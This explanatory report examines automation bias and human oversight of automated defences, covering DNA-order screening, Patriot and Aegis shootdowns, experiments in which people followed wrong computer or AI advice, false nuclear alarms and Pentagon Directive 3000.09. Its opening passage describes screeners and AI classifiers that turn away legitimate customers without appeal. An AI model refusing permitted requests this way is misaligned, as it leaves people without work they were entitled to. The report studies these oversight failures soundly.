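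Screening can also easily turn away legitimate customers. A company loses one sale if it refuses an unknown customer but could lose its reputation if it supplies an attacker, so its staff have a reason to refuse when in doubt. A refused customer can send more documents, but the people who made the mistake decide whether to correct it. The customer can also try another supplier, which may use the same list. A user blocked by an AI classifier may have no person to appeal to. An outside reviewer with a deadline of a few days could help both groups and record how often the defences are wrong.

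When screeners share a list, one faulty update can affect all of them. Under the American policy, NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern. SecureDNA currently passes common laboratory sequences that originally came from regulated microbes or human viruses. These sequences appear in about one order in 220. If an update dropped that exception, the share of orders that trigger an alert or a denial would rise by about half. Testing each new list on a sample of past orders, as with antivirus updates, would catch such a mistake before it stopped anyone's work.

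Screening mostly doesn't require the rushed decisions that did so much damage in air defence. A company can hold a DNA order until the next day and still ship it if the hold was a mistake, whereas a Patriot crew could not take back an interceptor that had hit. AI models answer within seconds only because users expect it, and a developer could hold a few doubtful requests for a person to review. The exception is a new epidemic, when laboratories everywhere need pieces of the same dangerous virus at once to develop tests and vaccines. Screeners would then have the most flagged orders to review when delay did the most harm. Companies and biosafety officers could prepare by approving outbreak laboratories in advance.

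## Which forms of human control reduced the harm

Most of the defences described so far rely on a person, such as a missile officer, a pilot or a reviewer at a DNA company, to catch the machine's mistakes. Psychologists have measured how well people do this by giving them a computer that is usually right and making it wrong on purpose. People do badly enough that human approval alone is weak protection, though results vary widely with the task and with what people can check for themselves.

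### A computer that was wrong 12 times in 100

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulation in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

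Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students who had only the gauges missed 3% of them, according to Aviation Today (2000). Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can evidently follow a machine they don't fully trust, perhaps because following it is less work than checking it.

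The aid still helped the students overall, who got 88.7 of 100 events right, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the events the aid handled correctly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If those rates held, the aid would have done more harm than good once more than about one in five of its outputs was wrong. This estimate treats every error as equally bad, but for a missile crew some errors are worse than others.

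In a simulator, virtually all the airline pilots shut down an engine when a display showed a false fire message, although they had five other indicators to check. Afterwards the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A crew's answers in a classroom are therefore poor evidence of how it will respond to an alarm.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a task closer to air defence. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries ten seconds, or seven in some rounds, to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

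They changed it 23% of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The study is better evidence of who listens to AI than of who is misled by it, because a change of answer could be from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, when guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

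*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) looked separately at wrong advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. When the AI disagreed with a participant about an image clear enough to check, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with the public's 52%. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice 8% of the time and the public 18%. The cadets had been taught more about AI, but they were also volunteers who took the test three years later, so it is hard to say what made the difference.

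Both groups far more often made the opposite error, keeping a wrong answer despite correct AI advice. The cadets did this in 44% of trials, 11 times as often as they accepted bad advice, and the public did it in 45%. A missile crew that made this error could let a real missile through. The experiment cannot separate distrust of AI from ordinary attachment to one's first answer.

The cadets may have resisted wrong advice so much better than the 1999 students partly because they had committed to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. The students received instructions from their aid while their hands were busy. Military crews usually work more like the students, since the computer's label appears with the track.

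### Doctors using AI

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their study as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. Most of the evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with sound advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Because the advice was wrong in only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

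Pathologists did better. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but they abandoned a correct first estimate for wrong advice about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

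Results were much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built up the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A real product would presumably be wrong less often, but people had similar false confidence in Patriot after the 1991 war.

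One trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who did not, so the doctors were apparently not copying its text. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have caught one.

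Better AI will not necessarily make people better at catching its mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate machine can still leave fewer errors uncaught. For example, if its error rate fell from 10% to 1% while the share of errors people caught fell from 60% to 20%, uncaught errors would fall from 4% of cases to 0.8%, although human checking would prevent far fewer errors than before.

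### What helped people to notice

Skitka's team tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Explaining to students that people over-rely on such aids, and how, cut the share of wrong instructions they followed from 64% to 43%. Ordering them to check every instruction had no reliable effect. Neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member, although the second person was also busy with arithmetic. None of the remedies reduced how many events students missed when the aid gave no prompt.

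Training therefore helps, but much less than a commander might hope. Flawed advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even though all of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot rule out that the training prevented an even larger drop. Experience with the task also seems to help. The senior radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than the junior ones, and experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also reports that seniority was strongly protective, but its sample was only 20 trainee radiologists.

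Holding people accountable has given mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they made airline pilots answerable for their performance in a simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who had been made accountable. Military crews already know that they will answer for a mistake, so further threats of blame would probably do little to reduce errors.

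Explaining an AI's output to its users does not reliably reduce harm. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Telling the Patriot crew that the Tornado's path matched that of an anti-radiation missile would have been accurate but would not have helped them. Showing the airliner's altitude beside its symbol might have helped the crew of Vincennes, because they could easily have seen that the plane was climbing.

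Correcting a machine also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A defensive system has the same problem if refusing a shot takes longer than approving it.

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, as *Trusting the Tool* notes. In a trial with 70 clinicians, however, accuracy was higher when the AI gave its opinion first (85%) than when the clinician did (82%), and was 75% with conventional resources alone, Everett, Bunning and Chen's *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* reports. For the two opinions to be independent, the AI must also answer without seeing the clinician's. When it went second, it tended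 to copy the clinician, even though it was instructed to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its output contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

On three well-known occasions during the Cold War, people did catch a warning system's error, with far more at stake than in any of these experiments.

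On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computer. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. They ruled out an attack within minutes, but fighter jets had already taken off.

On 3 June 1980, a failing computer chip put stray 2s into the missile counts that American command posts received. The displays showed two incoming missiles, then 220. The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors showed no attack. Bomber crews had started their engines before officers called off the alert. The fault recurred three days later.

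On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after registering sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Ground radar could not yet have confirmed this, so he had to rely on judgement. He did not fully trust the new system, and it seemed unlikely to him that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

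The American officers had several minutes and sensors that did not depend on the faulty computer. Petrov also had minutes, but his main advantage was a good reason to doubt the warning. All of them were deciding what to report, while others would decide whether to fire. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar has to assess the threat and decide whether to fire, all in a minute or less.

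These cases are weaker evidence of good judgement than they seem. No attack was under way on any of the three dates, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have been right each time. The cases show that people can hold back when faced with an alarming display, but not that they could have recognised a real attack. The American decisions were sound because they were based on separate evidence from satellites and radar, which would also have shown a real launch.

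### The arrangements compared

The table lists the main ways people have tried to limit the harm in the cases described so far. "Record" means experience in service, ideally from both before and after a change. "Test" means a trial of the real system, "experiment" means a controlled study, and "argument" means the measure makes sense but has little or no evidence behind it.

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it helped | Grade | Cost |
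|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The machine acts on a wrong label | A Patriot crew reportedly checked the flight data and held fire in 2003, but the captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg approved wrong shots | Record and experiment, both mixed | Staff, and time that a fast attack may not allow |
| Veto | The machine continues after an error | An engineer halted Cloudflare's address deletions at 25%, but two of three 737 MAX crews could not overcome MCAS | Record, mixed | Someone must watch constantly |
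| Moved authority | A crew with a narrow view decides alone | Patriot shot down no more aircraft in Iraq, but it also had no more missiles to stop | Record, too short | A missile may land before headquarters answers |
| Second independent source | One bad sensor or test triggers action | No crash attributed to the redesigned MCAS in four years; no BioWatch alarms for two years after new tests | Record | Delay, and more missed threats |
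| Authority limits | A wrong action repeats or grows | The redesigned MCAS; Auto GCAS, which has saved 12 pilots | Record | Decoys or a mass attack can use up the limit |
| Staged release | A faulty update reaches everyone | CrowdStrike and Cloudflare adopted it after their outages | Argument, with a short record | Some machines get protection late |
| Rollback | A known fault stays in place | CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 80 minutes, but most crashed machines could not download the replacement | Record, mixed | Someone must keep old versions and be able to reach broken machines |
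| Closed airspace | Airliners fly near nervous missile crews | It would have kept flight 752 on the ground | Argument | Stranded passengers, and crews may assume that any late arrival is hostile |
| Training on surprises | The crew trusts the machine in an unfamiliar case | Students warned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but Patriot crews still made similar errors in tests | Experiment and test, mixed | Instructors and longer postings |
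| Reporting degraded sensors | A missing signal looks like an enemy | The RAF chose a fuller cockpit warning after the Tornado's loss, but no results are public | Argument | More alerts, and a ship may have to hand over its task |

Independent checks and limits on the system's authority have the best records, and neither depends on a person noticing a problem as it happens. Boeing introduced both on the 737 MAX at the same time, along with better training, so no one can tell from the record how much each contributed.

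For rarer accidents, a clean record is weak evidence that a remedy worked. Patriot shot down about one aircraft per 20,500 coalition flights in Iraq. If nothing had improved, it would still have had about a 37% chance of shooting down none in the next 20,500 flights. That chance would fall to 5% only over about 61,000 flights. Few wars last long enough to include that many flights under similar conditions, so an air force that wants to know whether a remedy works has to stage difficult tests or count near misses.

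A measure with a low grade may still be useful. The argument for closing the airspace is very strong, and telling a crew that its identification equipment is broken takes little effort. Approval has been studied far more, and much of that research is discouraging.

The measures also depend on one another. An approval rule like Tehran's works only if the launcher cannot fire without approval, and moving authority to headquarters requires a working radio.

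### The Army, the Navy and Gettysburg

In November 2024, Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared how the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis. The two systems have much the same automatic modes, so any difference in how much crews trust them should come largely from differences between the services.

The Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and its training consisted largely of drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track even when Aegis could do it automatically, and its training manual gave them the responsibility. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the Army had leaned towards the machine's decisions and the Navy towards people's. They cited Vincennes as an example of the Navy's approach failing.

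A month later, Gettysburg fired on two American jets. People made that decision, as the Navy wanted, but they relied on an incomplete computer-generated picture of the airspace. A military service can favour human judgement and still have automation bias if its people get nearly all their evidence from computers.

The services also differed less than it seems, because the Army sometimes had a human in the loop too. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified track.

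The Navy may well be better than the Army at questioning its computers' output, but the accident record cannot show that. The comparison rests on a few accidents, with no count of how often either service's crews correctly held fire. Their conditions also differed, since Patriot was mainly defending against ballistic missiles, which leave less time than most threats to a ship, and a battery's control van has two operators, while a cruiser has a roomful of them.

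Gettysburg suggests that a good policy can stop working when crews have not trained together. Hawley lists aircraft carrier flight decks among the few workplaces that stay reliable under dangerous and unpredictable conditions, because people there remain alert to small signs of trouble. Gettysburg was guarding a carrier, but its crew had hardly trained with the rest of its group. The Army could copy the Navy's larger crews and manuals but gain little unless it also gave those crews time to practise together.

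### Seconds to decide

The experiments mostly support Hawley's doubt that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system. A tired officer can read a label and press a button in a few seconds, but can rarely find out in that time whether the label is right. Requiring the officer's approval may even do harm, because commanders may believe they have a safeguard and the officer may be left to take the blame. On this view, the decisions that matter are made earlier, when someone chooses the system's mode, sets the criteria for classifying a track as hostile, or lets airliners take off.

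Human control can reduce harm even when the officer is not especially wise. An officer who hesitates gives the situation time to change, which might have saved the Tornado. Ten seconds can be enough for a simple comparison. The West Point cadets had at most that long to look at each aircraft, and wrong advice rarely changed their minds. Requiring a separate human decision for each shot also keeps one software error from launching a whole salvo.

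Which side is right depends on what the person can see and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose a crew catches a share c of false alarms but wrongly refuses a share w of real ones. Let A be the number of false alarms, T the number of real threats, D the deaths from one wrongful shot, and M the deaths from one threat that gets through. Requiring approval saves lives if

c·A·D > w·T·M

Suppressing false alarms saves few lives compared with stopping missiles. In a month like the one in Iraq, with nine missiles and about four false alarms, a crew that caught every false alarm would save about eight lives if each wrongful shot would have killed two people. If each missile would kill a hundred, the crew would do more harm than good by refusing to fire at more than about one real missile in 110. That standard would be hard to meet. Participants in the aircraft experiment rejected good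 advice in more than 40% of trials where the AI disagreed with them, although a missile crew would presumably be more careful.

Requiring a crew to approve each shot can be a dangerous delay at a desert base and an obvious precaution near an airport. Over a city with airliners in the sky, if a wrongful shot would kill 176 people, a missile would kill ten, and there is one false alarm for each real threat, approval is worthwhile even for a crew that catches only one false alarm in ten. That crew would save an average of 17.6 lives per false alarm, more than the ten per real threat that would be lost if it let every missile through.

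Having the crew approve each shot within seconds is worthwhile when a wrongful shot could kill many people and the crew has some evidence that the computer did not use, such as an altitude reading, a list of expected flights or information from a quick call to another radar crew. When the crew has only the computer's label, its approval does little except delay the shot. Commanders would then do better to fix the computer's inputs or keep harmless aircraft away.

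### What the Pentagon's directive requires

American policy leaves this choice largely to commanders and designers. The Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each shot, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer. It sets no minimum time for a decision.

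The directive does require realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, and designs that reduce the chance and the consequences of unintended attacks. A weapon should stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed missile attacks. That exemption covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do, though the rules on design and testing still apply.

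By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that it urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The experiments suggest that such training would help somewhat.

The directive's most useful provision for these cases may be its requirement for an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives them clear feedback on the system's status. Gettysburg fell short of that standard before anyone had to decide whether to fire, because the watch team did not know that the ship's identification equipment was failing.
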